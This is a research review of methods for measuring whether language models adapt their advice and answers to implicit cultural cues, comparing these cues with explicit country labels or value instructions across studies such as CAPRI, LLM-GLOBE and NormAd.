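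In *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could spot violations of cultural norms in short message exchanges. Early versions of the messages included the age, gender or nationality of the people involved, which made the violations easier for the model to identify. The researchers worried that it was relying on surface cues, so they rewrote the messages without these details, then added them back later as controlled variables. They left out individualism because they considered it too broad.

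The eight hand-written exchanges still vary more than one thing. In one pair, an employee at the high pole of power distance asks a manager at the low pole for help with a presentation. The manager refuses in the version with a violation and agrees happily in the version without one. A model could distinguish the two versions by the refusal alone, even if it had learned nothing about power distance.

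### Asking people to check the scenarios

Outside raters are useful because authors can't easily judge whether their own scenarios are fair. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn ten topics from the World Values Survey into forced-choice scenarios. For instance, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Two people and Claude Opus 4.7 then checked 300 scenarios for relevance to the topic, bias towards either option and realism.

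296 of the 300 scenarios passed by majority vote. The two people gave the same verdict on 87 percent of scenarios, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.06. Raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance, so kappa can be close to zero whether or not they are careful. One person found 15 scenarios that favoured an option, the other found none, and Claude found 25. Mixing in deliberately bad scenarios, like the first draft about the chef, would show whether the raters can catch them.

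Dang and colleagues also gave 65 Vietnamese respondents both the survey questions and matching scenarios. Respondents' survey answers about respect for authority correlated at 0.58 with their scenario choices, which is encouraging for testing power distance with scenarios. For national pride, the correlation was 0.12, and the scenarios had shifted towards contrasting nationalism with cosmopolitanism.

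### Counting choices or reading probabilities

*CDEval* samples several answers to the same question and counts the choices. This works with any model that can reply to a prompt, including one that reasons at length before it answers. But six or even 30 answers give only a rough estimate of how likely the model is to choose a given pole.

With models that make their token probabilities available, a researcher can read the estimate directly. Dierking and colleagues look at the first token of the answer and compare the probabilities of the two option labels. They do this once with the options in each order and average the results for each pole:

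Score for the high pole = ½ [p₁(high) + p₂(high)]

Suppose the option of leaving the dessert to the chef is listed first, as A, and the model gives it a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30. When the order is reversed, the same option becomes B, and the model gives it 0.40. The model seems to clearly favour deference in the first order and to favour discussion in the second. The average of 0.55 shows only a slight leaning towards deference.

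Dierking and colleagues then record which pole has the higher average. This makes it easy to count how many questions fall on each side, but an average of 0.55 counts the same as one of 0.99, so a change from 0.95 to 0.55 after a cultural cue would not show up. Keeping the probabilities is better for measuring small shifts.

Dang and colleagues do keep them. They use each scenario in only one order, chosen at random, and calculate the score from the model's raw values for the two labels (z):

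P = exp(z₊) / [exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)]

The plus sign marks the option for the positive pole, and the minus sign marks the option for the negative pole. The formula ignores every token except the two labels. If a model gives A a probability of 0.06 and B 0.02, and spreads the other 0.92 over openings such as "It depends", the score for A is 0.75. This looks like a firm preference, even though the model would usually avoid choosing. Researchers should therefore also report the two labels' total probability.

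Dang and colleagues argue that this method measures a model's underlying preferences rather than its surface answers. Direct survey questions did cause problems in their tests of small open models. Llama refused 30 percent of the questions under a detailed country description, and 40 percent of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. But the probability of the letter A is also part of the model's output, and it depends on the wording and order of the options. A model that reasons before it answers also has no single first-token probability, because the probability of its final choice depends on the reasoning it has just written.

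### Reading advice in the model's own words

People who ask a chatbot about a disagreement at work usually get several paragraphs of advice. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten questions from each dimension without answer options, and in five cases out of six it discussed both sides without stating a preference. A forced choice therefore measures a preference that the model may never state in ordinary use. Free text shows what the user would read, including the reasons, but someone has to score it.

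In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked the model for advice but told it to choose a side. They used 50 dilemmas for each of five dimensions, leaving out indulgence. They wrote all the individualism dilemmas by hand, but for each of the other dimensions they wrote ten and had GPT-3.5 generate the rest. In one condition, they explicitly told the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries. In another, they instead translated the question into a language closely tied to the country. They then compared the share of answers at one pole of the dimension with the country's Hofstede score.

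The researchers checked by hand that each dilemma fitted its dimension, but the main text gives no figure for how often raters agreed on which side an answer took. The missing figure matters less than usual because the models had to pick a side, though some of the quoted answers are colourful enough that raters could disagree about them.

Under the country instruction, the correlations for individualism were all positive, from 0.18 for Llama 3 to 0.46 for Command R+ and GPT-4o. For power distance, four of the five models had negative correlations, as low as −0.49 for GPT-4. Unless those figures count answers favoring low power distance, GPT-4 recommended deference less often for countries with more hierarchical values. The significance tests are hard to accept because a correlation of −0.03 is marked with two stars. A correlation that small could not be significant with 36 countries as the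 observations, so the calculation probably treated many answers from the same country as independent.

Kharchenko and colleagues conclude that models can tell opposing values apart but don't apply them consistently in their advice. More than 80 percent of answers favoured long-term orientation, whatever the country or language, and all the models preferred cooperation to competition. The dilemmas themselves may explain some of this uniformity. One asks whether children who have been fighting over toys for days should compete or negotiate, and few advisers in any country would recommend competing.

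Counting choices misses information in the written answers. Two of Command R+'s answers as a Japanese person recommended an open-plan office. One linked it to traditional Japanese values, while the other mentioned being Japanese and then gave general reasons such as collaboration. Most of Llama 3's Russian answers included the word "comrade". An answer can therefore match the expected pole because of a stereotype, or without any cultural reasoning.

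### Using models as judges

To rate thousands of long answers, researchers usually use an LLM judge, which is a language model with a scoring guide. Dierking and colleagues use GPT-5.6-Luna with a seven-point scale. Such ratings can record a mild leaning that a forced choice would count fully toward one pole, but they also reflect the judge's own errors and preferences.

In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) based their test on GLOBE, a survey project that built on Hofstede's work and has nine dimensions, including power distance. For each dimension, they wrote ten open questions and had GPT-4 write 90 more, for a total of 900. Four American and four Chinese models answered in up to 100 tokens. To limit the influence of any single judge, the researchers had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b each rate every answer from 1 to 7.

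To combine the ratings, Karinshak and colleagues had people rate 216 answers and used 144 of them to find the weights that best predicted the human ratings:

Score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude − 0.016 × Ernie + 0.014 × Qwen − 0.372 × L + b

L is 1 for answers in Chinese and 0 for answers in English, and b is a constant. The two Chinese judges have almost no weight, so the jury, which was meant to balance American and Chinese models, consists in practice of GPT-4 and Claude. On the 72 remaining answers, the combined score explained 88 percent of the variance in the human ratings and was off by 0.64 points on average.

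The 88 percent is weak evidence that the judge can score answers within a single dimension. The answers came from all nine dimensions, and average ratings ranged from about 2.5 on power distance to more than 6 on gender equality, so a judge could explain much of the variance just by getting these broad differences right. A study of power distance needs a judge that can rank two answers to the same question about a boss, but the 72 answers include only about eight per dimension. The human raters also settled their disagreements by discussion before the comparison, so the figures don't show how far they agreed at first.

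Karinshak and colleagues also had the models rate statements from the original GLOBE survey. On power distance, the Chinese models averaged 4.70 and the American ones 3.41. In the open answers, the averages were much closer, at 2.53 and 2.45. The researchers attribute much of the survey gap to the way models use rating scales, since GLM-4 gave high ratings on every dimension. They consider the open answers more valid, partly because the models' results agree better there. However, a judge that misses real differences could also produce similar results.

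In one of their questions, which closely resembles the example of the employee who spots a mistake, a new recruit notices an issue in a senior leader's plan and has to decide whether to say anything. GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0 both answered yes. GPT-4's answer added that it would consider raising the issue privately, and Ernie's that it would choose the right moment. Karinshak and colleagues classify both answers as low power distance with tact. But as in the first draft about the chef, there is a practical reason to speak up, since someone who fully accepts the leader's authority may still want the plan to succeed.

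Two judge models can score the same answers differently. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 rated 840 pieces of advice from 1 to 5 on individualism. Their ratings correlated at 0.575, so each judge's ratings account for only about a third of the variance in the other's. On deference to authority and two other scales, Llama rated nearly every answer close to neutral, so the paper uses only DeepSeek's ratings for those scales. A judge that rates almost everything neutral would make any model look insensitive to a cultural cue.

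### Scoring the statements in advance

Researchers can also do the difficult rating before the model answers. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* started with 1,534 debates from Kialo, a website for structured arguments, and ended up with 281 statements relevant to at least one of Hofstede's dimensions. Each statement received a score for what agreeing with it would imply, from −2 (strongly toward the low pole) to +2 (strongly toward the high pole), with no zero. For example, agreeing that the United States should abolish the Electoral College counts as −1 on power distance, and disagreeing counts as +1. The tested model lists arguments on both sides and then agrees or disagrees, so nobody has to interpret its prose.

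GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 scored the statements in English and Chinese, and the researchers took the median. Four people checked a sample of 56 statements. They accepted about 95 percent of the models' judgments that a statement was relevant to a dimension, but were much less sure what agreement with it meant. Two people's scores differed by an average of 1.16 points on power distance and 1.20 on individualism. The median of the human scores was closer to the models' median, differing by an average of 0.54 on power distance. However, medians hide disagreement, and if informed people can't agree on what agreeing with a statement implies about hierarchy, a precise average score may not mean much.

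The same four models also took the test. If their outputs misrepresent power distance in the same way, the error affects both the scoring key and the answers.

The main finding is that American and Chinese models differ in the same direction as people in the two countries on all six dimensions. But the comparison exaggerates the contrast because it includes only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. With all the relevant statements included, the power distance scores were −0.43 for DeepSeek and −0.04 for Qwen, both in Chinese, and −0.10 for GPT in English. DeepSeek was closer to the low pole than GPT, and the two Chinese models were further apart than GPT and Qwen.

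## How is an implicit cue scored against an explicit instruction?

The effect of a cue is the difference between a model's scores on the same scenarios with and without it. A small difference can have several causes. Suppose a model recommends deferring to the boss just as rarely after a description of the strict office as it did before. The model may not associate formal titles and silent juniors with high power distance. It may make that association but be unable to recommend deference, because its training has pushed nearly every answer towards speaking up. Or it may have both the association and the ability, but treat the description as irrelevant to the question.

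An explicit instruction to defer tests a model's ability to do so. Dierking and colleagues use a separate recognition question to test whether the model knows which action fits each pole. They give it a description of one pole and a scenario with two actions, then ask which action fits the description better. They tell the model that they are not asking about its own preference. If a model identifies the right action for both poles but doesn't choose it when instructed to, they call this a "won't" failure. If it can't identify the action either, they call it a "can't" failure. In the models they had trained towards one pole, most failures to follow instructions were "can't" failures.

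A researcher can test a cue in a similar way by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what the office's customs suggest about attitudes to authority. If the model answers correctly and follows an instruction to defer, but gives its usual advice after the cue, it isn't treating the cue as relevant. This is not always a fault, since an employee who describes such an office may want help getting around its customs.

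### Shifts, gap and ratio

N is the share of high-pole answers in the neutral condition, C is the share with a cue, and E is the share with an explicit instruction. These three numbers give four measures.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit shift | C − N | 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.12 |
| Explicit shift | E − N | 0.84 − 0.24 = 0.60 |
| Gap (explicit shift minus implicit shift) | E − C | 0.84 − 0.36 = 0.48 |
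| Relative sensitivity | (C − N) / (E − N) | 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20 |

In the example, a model chooses the high power distance action in 24 of 100 scenarios by default, in 36 when each scenario contains a cue, and in 84 when the prompt instructs it to follow the high pole. The cue adds 12 such choices and the instruction adds 60, so the cue has a fifth of the instruction's effect.

Researchers routinely report how far a model's answers shift from a condition without a cue, but they use different units. Veselovsky and colleagues report a gap between implicit and explicit prompts, but for factual answers. This report uses "relative sensitivity" only as a convenient label, since no published standard defines it.

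Two models can have the same gap but different relative sensitivities. A second model with the same default might reach 0.26 with the cue and 0.74 with the instruction. Its gap is also 0.48, but its relative sensitivity is 0.02/0.50, or 0.04. Relative sensitivity should be calculated from the shares for the whole set of scenarios. Averaging a separate ratio for each scenario fails because the instruction leaves many individual answers unchanged, which makes the denominator zero.

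The closest published ratio uses Hofstede's scores as its denominator. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave the VSM13 to JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for every answer option and never writes text. JEV answered as 12 Saudi personas and 12 matching American ones. The researchers then compared d, the difference between JEV's Saudi and American scores on the six dimensions, with h, the same difference in Hofstede's scores:

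Share = (d · h) / (h · h)

The dot means multiplying the two differences on each dimension and adding the six products. A share of 100 percent means that JEV's answers moved as far as Hofstede's scores differ, in the same overall direction. The VSM13 constants cancel out. In English, the share was 87 percent. The table shows the calculation, with the last row following from the formula.

| Saudi minus American | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence |
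|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede | +55 | −66 | −2 | +34 | +10 | −16 |
| JEV | +36.8 | −73.6 | +9.6 | +15.5 | −33.0 | −43.2 |
| Points added to the share | 22.7 | 54.6 | −0.2 | 5.9 | −3.7 | 7.8 |

Individualism accounts for well over half of the share. On power distance, JEV covered 67 percent of Hofstede's difference. It got the direction of the difference in long-term orientation wrong, which lowers the share by less than 4 points, and it exaggerated the difference in indulgence almost threefold, which raises the share. Asseri and Asseri therefore also report a discrepancy, which counts errors in every direction. JEV's discrepancy was 62 percent, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the score of a model whose Saudi and American answers are identical.

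### When the ratio misleads

Relative sensitivity can be high even when a model's answers change little. With an implicit shift of 0.08 and an explicit shift of 0.10, it is 0.80, four times the figure in the first example, although the cue changed the total by 8 answers in 100 instead of 12. The ratio is high because the explicit instruction failed, which is common. *DiSCo* (2026), a study of bias in models' cultural preferences, found that the two best models did not follow an explicit cultural directive about 34 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 Nano failed about half the time. The average failure rate across models was 59 percent for Northern Nigeria, while the models followed directives for the United Kingdom and the United States more readily. If a cue had the same small effect for every culture, the ratio would be highest for the cultures where the explicit instruction worked worst.

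A default near one end of the scale also limits how far a score can move toward that end. From 0.24, the share of high-pole answers can rise by 0.76 but fall by only 0.24. Suppose an egalitarian cue lowers it to 0.14 and an egalitarian instruction lowers it to 0.04. The relative sensitivity is then 0.10/0.20, or 0.50, against 0.20 for the hierarchical cue. Because the egalitarian instruction could lower the share by at most 0.24, the much higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean the model is more responsive to egalitarian cues.

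One partial remedy is to convert each share p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before calculating the shifts. This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a small change in the share can reflect a large change in how firmly the model leans. The ratios become 0.33 for the egalitarian cue and 0.21 for the hierarchical one, which removes much of the contrast. Log-odds are undefined for a share of exactly 0 or 1, which is more likely to occur with small sets of scenarios.

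An explicit cue can have little effect when a model's default output is already close to the culture the cue names. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) added a place to the prompts of six text-to-image systems and scored the pictures on Hofstede's dimensions. With prompts in English, adding China raised the average power distance score by 0.31 and lowered individualism by 0.22. Adding the United States changed no dimension by more than 0.06, because pictures from prompts without a place were already much like the American ones. A shift this small doesn't mean that the systems resist American values, and using it as a denominator would make a ratio unstable.

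The direction of the shifts matters too. If a cue lowers a score by 0.05 and the instruction raises it by 0.50, the relative sensitivity is −0.10, and the minus sign shows that the shifts are in opposite directions. But if the cue and the instruction both lower a score that they should raise, the ratio is positive and looks normal. The models' French scores on power distance in Luther and Brown's six-country study suggest that this can easily happen.

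The same cue can also push two models in opposite directions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, naming the user's country made all three models' advice more collectivist. When the prompt was also in the user's native language, Claude's advice moved further towards collectivism, but Gemini's moved back towards autonomy. Averaging those two models' results could hide the effect of language.

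### Shifts that cancel out

Suppose a cue changes 15 of 100 answers from low to high power distance and another 15 from high to low. The implicit shift is zero, but the flip rate, the share of scenarios with different answers in two conditions, is 30 percent. Miao and colleagues use flip rates of this kind, which they call divergence scores.

A model can shift in opposite directions in different kinds of situation, leaving its overall shift close to zero. Dang and colleagues saw this when they altered models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) instead of the prompts. Qwen moved by 0.15 towards self-expression, one of the WVS value axes, in workplace scenarios and by 0.22 away from it in legal ones, but its overall shift was −0.0013. A cue about hierarchy could similarly make a model more deferential in office scenarios and less so in family ones, so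 researchers should report shifts by domain as well as overall.

Some answers would have changed without any cue. To find out how many, a researcher can run the neutral prompts twice and compare the two runs. If the neutral runs differ on 18 of the 100 scenarios, and the cued run differs from a neutral run on 30, the cue's excess flip rate is 30 − 18 = 12 percentage points.

This subtraction can understate a cue's effect when the cue makes the answers more consistent. In a scenario where the model chooses the high pole with a probability of 0.6 in the neutral condition and 0.9 with the cue, two neutral runs will differ 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A neutral run and a run with the cue will differ only 42 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9). The excess is −6 points, even though the cue had a large effect.

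Repeating the runs with the cue solves the problem. Two runs with the cue differ 18 percent of the time, so the average flip rate within a condition is (48 + 18)/2, or 33 percent. Subtracting this from the 42 percent flip rate between conditions leaves 9 points. For a single scenario, the expected difference is the square of the change in probability, here 0.3² = 0.09. Squares can't be negative, so rises in some scenarios no longer cancel out falls in others.

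Some models' answers vary very little between repeated calls. JEV's most probable answer was the same in all 30 calls for 83 to 89 percent of prompts, depending on how Asseri and Asseri formulated the request. Even when answers are this stable, the extra text itself, rather than its cultural content, may cause a flip. Miao and colleagues reduce this risk with a neutral condition that keeps the whole conversation and replaces only the cues, for example a French shop with "an online platform". For the strict office, the neutral message could describe the building's car park at similar length.

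### How precise is the ratio?

The ratio needs a confidence interval because the cued and instructed shifts are both estimates. A bootstrap approximates how much the ratio would vary with other scenarios of the same kind. The researcher draws 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. After this is repeated several thousand times, the middle 95 percent of the ratios form the 95 percent confidence interval. Each scenario's neutral, cued and instructed answers have to be drawn together, because a scenario whose answers shift easily under a cue will often shift under an instruction too.

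The width of the interval depends on which answers moved and in which direction. In the example with a relative sensitivity of 0.20, if the instruction moved 60 answers up and none down, and the cue moved 12 of those 60 up and none down, the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.30. If the cue instead moved 20 of the 60 up and 8 other answers down, the implicit shift is still 0.12, but the interval widens to about 0.05 to 0.35. With only 100 scenarios, a relative sensitivity of 0.20 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.30.

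More runs of the same prompts would help only a little. Asseri and Asseri collected 288,000 answers, but treated the 12 matched pairs of personas as their sample because repeated calls returned almost the same probabilities. They resampled those pairs 4,000 times and got an interval of 80.5 to 93.9 percent for the English share. This interval reflects variation across the personas they wrote and doesn't account for errors in Hofstede's scores.

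A small explicit shift makes the interval almost useless. Suppose an instruction moved 18 answers up and 8 down, for a shift of 0.10. The 95 percent interval for that shift alone runs from about 0 to 0.20. In some draws the denominator will be close to zero or negative, so the ratio will be very large or have the wrong sign. It is better not to report a ratio then. Even when the ratio is stable, readers need to see the two shifts beside it.

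### Three kinds of explicit prompt

Studies use the word "explicit" for prompts that make very different demands on a model.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model has to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Country label | "I live in Turkey" | A judgement that the country matters to the question, and knowledge of the country |
| Request to answer as a person from a country | "Imagine you are a young female from Saudi Arabia" | Beliefs about the values of people there |
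| Described value to follow | An instruction to give appropriate deference to hierarchy and leaders | The ability to apply the value to the scenario |

A country label makes clear which country the user means but, like an implicit cue, leaves open whether the country should affect the answer. If neither changes the advice, the model may be treating nationality as irrelevant to a disagreement at work.

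An explicit instruction tells the model that the cultural background is relevant. In one version of their prompt, Asseri and Asseri follow the example in the table with a request to answer as a person from that background. This tests the model's picture of the country, which may be wrong or stereotyped. On long-term orientation, for example, JEV did respond to the request, but in the wrong direction. The amount of detail in the persona also matters. The English share was 96 percent for personas with only a country and 85 percent for those that also had a gender and an age group.

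When the prompt describes a value, the model needs no beliefs about any country. Dierking and colleagues supply the value as a "decision principle" and tell the model not to assume a nationality. They also tell it that the principle overrides every other consideration and that any answer inconsistent with it is wrong. For free-text answers, they ask the model to write as though it had long held the view, without quoting it or revealing that it was supplied. This is the cleanest test of whether a model can act on a value, but the prompt is far more forceful than any cue, which tends to make the denominator of relative sensitivity large and the ratio small.

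Results from *NormAd* (2024), a test of whether models can judge the social acceptability of behaviour in short stories, suggest that performance depends on the kind of context in the prompt. Given only the country, GPT-4 had an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.39. This rose to 0.52 when the prompt added a relevant value and to 0.87 when it stated the applicable rule. Adding a value didn't always help. The score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 0.47 to 0.23 with the value, then rose to 0.65 with the rule. But a rule can nearly state the answer, so the scores with a rule mostly show that a model can apply what it has just read.

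The choice of explicit condition can decide the result of a comparison. Suppose a cue produces a shift of 0.12, a country label 0.15, a request to answer as someone from the country 0.40 and a described value 0.60. The cue's relative sensitivity, its shift divided by that of the explicit condition, is then 0.80, 0.30 or 0.20. The described value is the natural comparison for the strict office, which conveys attitudes to hierarchy without suggesting a country. For a name or a place, a request to answer as someone from that country is a closer comparison, since both rely on what the model associates with the country. Adding the described value would show whether a weak response comes from those associations or from an inability to act on the value.

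### A published comparison, using facts

Veselovsky and colleagues call their measure the explicit–implicit localization gap. Their paper, which appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, treats the language of the question as the implicit cue and a country label as the explicit condition. In simplified notation:

Gap = P(local answer | label + English question) − P(local answer | translated question)

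The first term is the probability of the locally correct answer when a statement such as "I live in Turkey" precedes a question in English. The second is the probability of the same answer when the question is in Turkish and the prompt names no country.

The benchmark has 11,974 items for Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question has two answer options, one of them American. The researchers ask, for instance, which of two names is more likely to be the user's, or which alcoholic drink is most common "around here", and average the results over both orders of the options. The table gives the share of locally correct answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

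| Questions | Items in the benchmark | Language only | With country label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,854 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Cities | 3,380 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Food, traditions and laws, written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 3,372 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Adapted from the existing test CulturalBench | 1,368 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so the language of the question helped little on three of the four sets. Across seven models, the gap between explicit instructions and implicit cues was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya was built to be multilingual. The gap was smaller for larger models, at 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

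The formula compares two questions that differ in both language and label, so a model that understands Bengali poorly will have a large gap even if it responds well to cues. The United States also had a gap, though both questions were in English and only the label differed. Gemma 2 9B's score there rose from 0.60 to 0.90.

Some of the questions can't be answered sensibly without the label. When the prompt gave no context, GPT-4o declined 64 percent of the city questions and 32 percent of the name questions, though it refused somewhat less often in the local language. Declining to guess where a stranger lives is not really a cultural failure. The label makes the city questions almost trivial, which helps explain why the gap for cities is so large.

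A smaller experiment in the same paper tests a cue closer to the implicit ones in ordinary messages. The researchers put a single word before the question, such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul" for Turkey, and the gap shrank greatly for all models and languages. This is good evidence that a model can infer a country from a very small hint. In the city questions, though, a word like "Istanbul" may also be one of the two options, so the model could just be repeating it.

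The paper also has evidence that the missing answers are not due to missing knowledge. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations for prompts with and without the label and averaged the difference. They then added this average to the activations while the model answered questions without a label. In Bengali, the share of local answers rose from 0.62 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 when the prompt included the label. Because one option was always American, the change might only have made the model avoid American answers, so they repeated the test with five options from five cultures. The share of local answers rose from 0.42 to 0.72 for Bangladesh, but only from 0.23 to 0.31 for France.

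All of this concerns cultural knowledge, not values. For facts, a reasonable goal is no gap between the model's scores with the implicit cue and with the explicit instruction. But for values, a model would also have no gap if it deferred as much after reading a Turkish name as it does when told to defer, and many users would find that insulting.

### Priming experiments with people

Psychologists have long tested how hints about culture affect people. In a priming experiment, participants complete a task that brings an idea to mind, then a second task that seems unrelated. Researchers often prime collectivism by having participants circle "we" and "our" in a story about a trip to the city, and individualism by using a version with "I" and "my" instead. In another method, participants spend two minutes thinking about either what they have in common with their family and friends or what makes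 them different from those people.

Oyserman and Lee (2008), in *Does Culture Influence What and How We Think?*, combined 67 such studies with 6,240 participants, nearly all students. They measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Overall, people primed with individualism differed from those primed with collectivism by 0.34, which Oyserman and Lee class as small. The difference fell to 0.17 when they adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found no effect.

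| Outcome or type of prime | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Sense of closeness and obligation to others | 0.61 |
| Ways of thinking, such as comparing or connecting things | 0.54 |
| Values | 0.29 |
| Self-description | 0.26 |
| Language as the prime, all outcomes | 0.10 |
| Language as the prime, values only | 0.01 |

Values shifted less than people's sense of obligation to others. The language of the questionnaire had almost no effect on values, but only four studies tested this. Two of the four took place in Hong Kong under British rule, where people may have associated English with colonial power more than with individualism.

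These figures are not directly comparable with a model's, because the human figure depends on how much people differ from one another, while the model's depends on how much its answers differ between scenarios and runs. By a common conversion, a rise from 0.24 to 0.36 in a model's share of high-pole answers corresponds to a d of about 0.32, which is close to the human average, but the two could match by accident.

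In the 14 human studies that had an unprimed control group, priming individualism and priming collectivism each shifted answers by about a third of a standard deviation. Oyserman and Lee point out that the control group isn't free of culture, since unprimed Americans probably think in individualist terms already. A model's default answers may not be culturally neutral either.

*New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* describes a later experiment in which students saw American, Chinese or neutral pictures and then rated statements such as "I sometimes believe two things that contradict each other." They agreed more after American pictures than after Chinese ones (d = 0.42). This is surprising because psychologists usually associate tolerance of contradiction with East Asian cultures. Chinese pictures made little difference compared with neutral ones (d = 0.11,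 interval −0.24 to 0.45). Similarly, adding the United States to a prompt hardly changed the generated images.

Priming studies are designed to keep participants from noticing what the researchers want, so they rarely include an explicit instruction to answer as a collectivist would. They measure how far an implicit cue shifts people's answers, but usually provide no shift from an explicit instruction to divide that by.

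## Do models act on cultural cues they are not told to follow?

Models act on cultural cues, but they recognise them far more often than they use them. The clearest evidence comes from CAPRI, a test by Miao and colleagues that measures both in the same conversations. It covers Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Naming the country and using its units

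Each conversation ends with a question about a picture. In one, a user contacts customer support about a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The chatbot asks for a name and phone number, and the user gives the name "Antoine" and a number in the French format. A few turns later, the user asks what the temperature is. The answer should be in Celsius for Antoine and in Fahrenheit for an American called James.

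Miao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 516 templates and fill the gaps with names, shops, newspapers or postcodes from each country. This produced 4,992 conversations, 3,672 of which concern temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, for which each country has a correct unit. Each conversation has six versions.

| Version | What comes before the question |
|---|---|
| Null | Nothing |
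| Neutral | The whole conversation, with generic phrases in place of the cues |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue |
| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue |
| Full | The whole conversation with both cues |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus a country label, such as "I am from France" |

The models had to name the user's country and, in a separate task, answer the question with a number and a unit. Only the unit counted. The prompt for the second task asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background, so the models only had to work out what that background was.

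Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they used the right unit roughly 30 to 60 percent of the time. They named the country correctly about 80 percent of the time with one cue and almost always with two. Use of the right unit rose much more slowly and still lagged behind with two cues. The country label narrowed the gap between naming the country and using its unit for every model except Llama 3.2 11B, which seems unable to connect countries with their units.

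Without cues, models that guessed a country mostly guessed the United States, but in the other task they tended to prefer metric units for everything except prices, which they gave in dollars. Metric units are correct for most of the ten countries, so a model that always used them, with dollars for prices, would score 74 percent while ignoring the user. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model adapts to the user unless the score rises as cues are added.

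Miao and colleagues also had people who had lived in each country play the chatbot. These participants used the right unit 91 percent of the time, so the cues are clear enough to act on. The 91 percent excludes annotators who mostly answered wrongly, though, and accuracy was only 75 percent on the American conversations used as a control.

The models did much better when the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering. Their accuracy on units then matched or exceeded their accuracy at naming the country. Reasoning without this instruction helped less. Evidently, the models could infer the country and had learned its units, but they often failed to combine the two.

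Larger models also linked country to unit explicitly more often. Miao and colleagues searched the guided reasoning for statements such as "the user is from China, so maybe the unit should be km/h". They found one in 71 percent of cases for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 97 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version. For the three sizes of Gemma 4, from smallest to largest, the figures were 3, 37 and 93 percent. These are probably underestimates, because the search relied on fixed phrases and missed links that a model only implied.

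### When a changed answer isn't cultural

The questions in the other 1,320 conversations have no correct answer. The user asks either what time of day a clock shows, with options from "morning" to "night", or how many things are in a picture, with options from "few" to "almost all". People in different countries use these words differently. The table shows how often each model's answer differed from its answer in the neutral version.

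| Model | With implicit cues | With the country label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.9% | 8.6% |

The margin of error is about ±1.5 points, so only Qwen shows a clear difference. Its answers changed more often in response to the cues than to the label. These flip rates count changes in any direction, so they don't show that Qwen is especially sensitive to culture.

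The first cue changed one of Gemini's answers about the time of day from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, and the second moved the boundary between noon and afternoon for seven. If Gemini were following local usage, its answers for Iran, Brazil and Japan should not shift in the same way. The one-cue prompt is also shorter than the neutral one, and length alone could affect the answer.

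Individual cases can also look arbitrary. When asked about a basket of eggs, Gemini answered "some" in the neutral version, "half" for a user called Lucas who mentioned samba, and "some" again when the user said "I am from Brazil".

### Values are harder than units

A model can choose units of measurement from the country alone, because they are conventions rather than values. It may infer from a phone number that an employee is French, but nationality doesn't show whether that employee accepts hierarchy or wants advice based on accepting it. Results on units therefore can't predict how much a cue will change answers on power distance or individualism.

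Advice has no correct answers to check it against either. If asking about the user's background led a model to give more deferential advice about a boss, we would have no way to show that the new advice was better.

A cue can also reveal a value directly, rather than by suggesting a country. *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (Liu, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice such cues. Its benchmark, CQ-Bench, consists of stories in which four or five characters chat about everyday matters. Their remarks imply attitudes to statements from the WVS and a related collection of opinion surveys, for example that work is a duty towards society, but the characters are meant never to state those attitudes outright.

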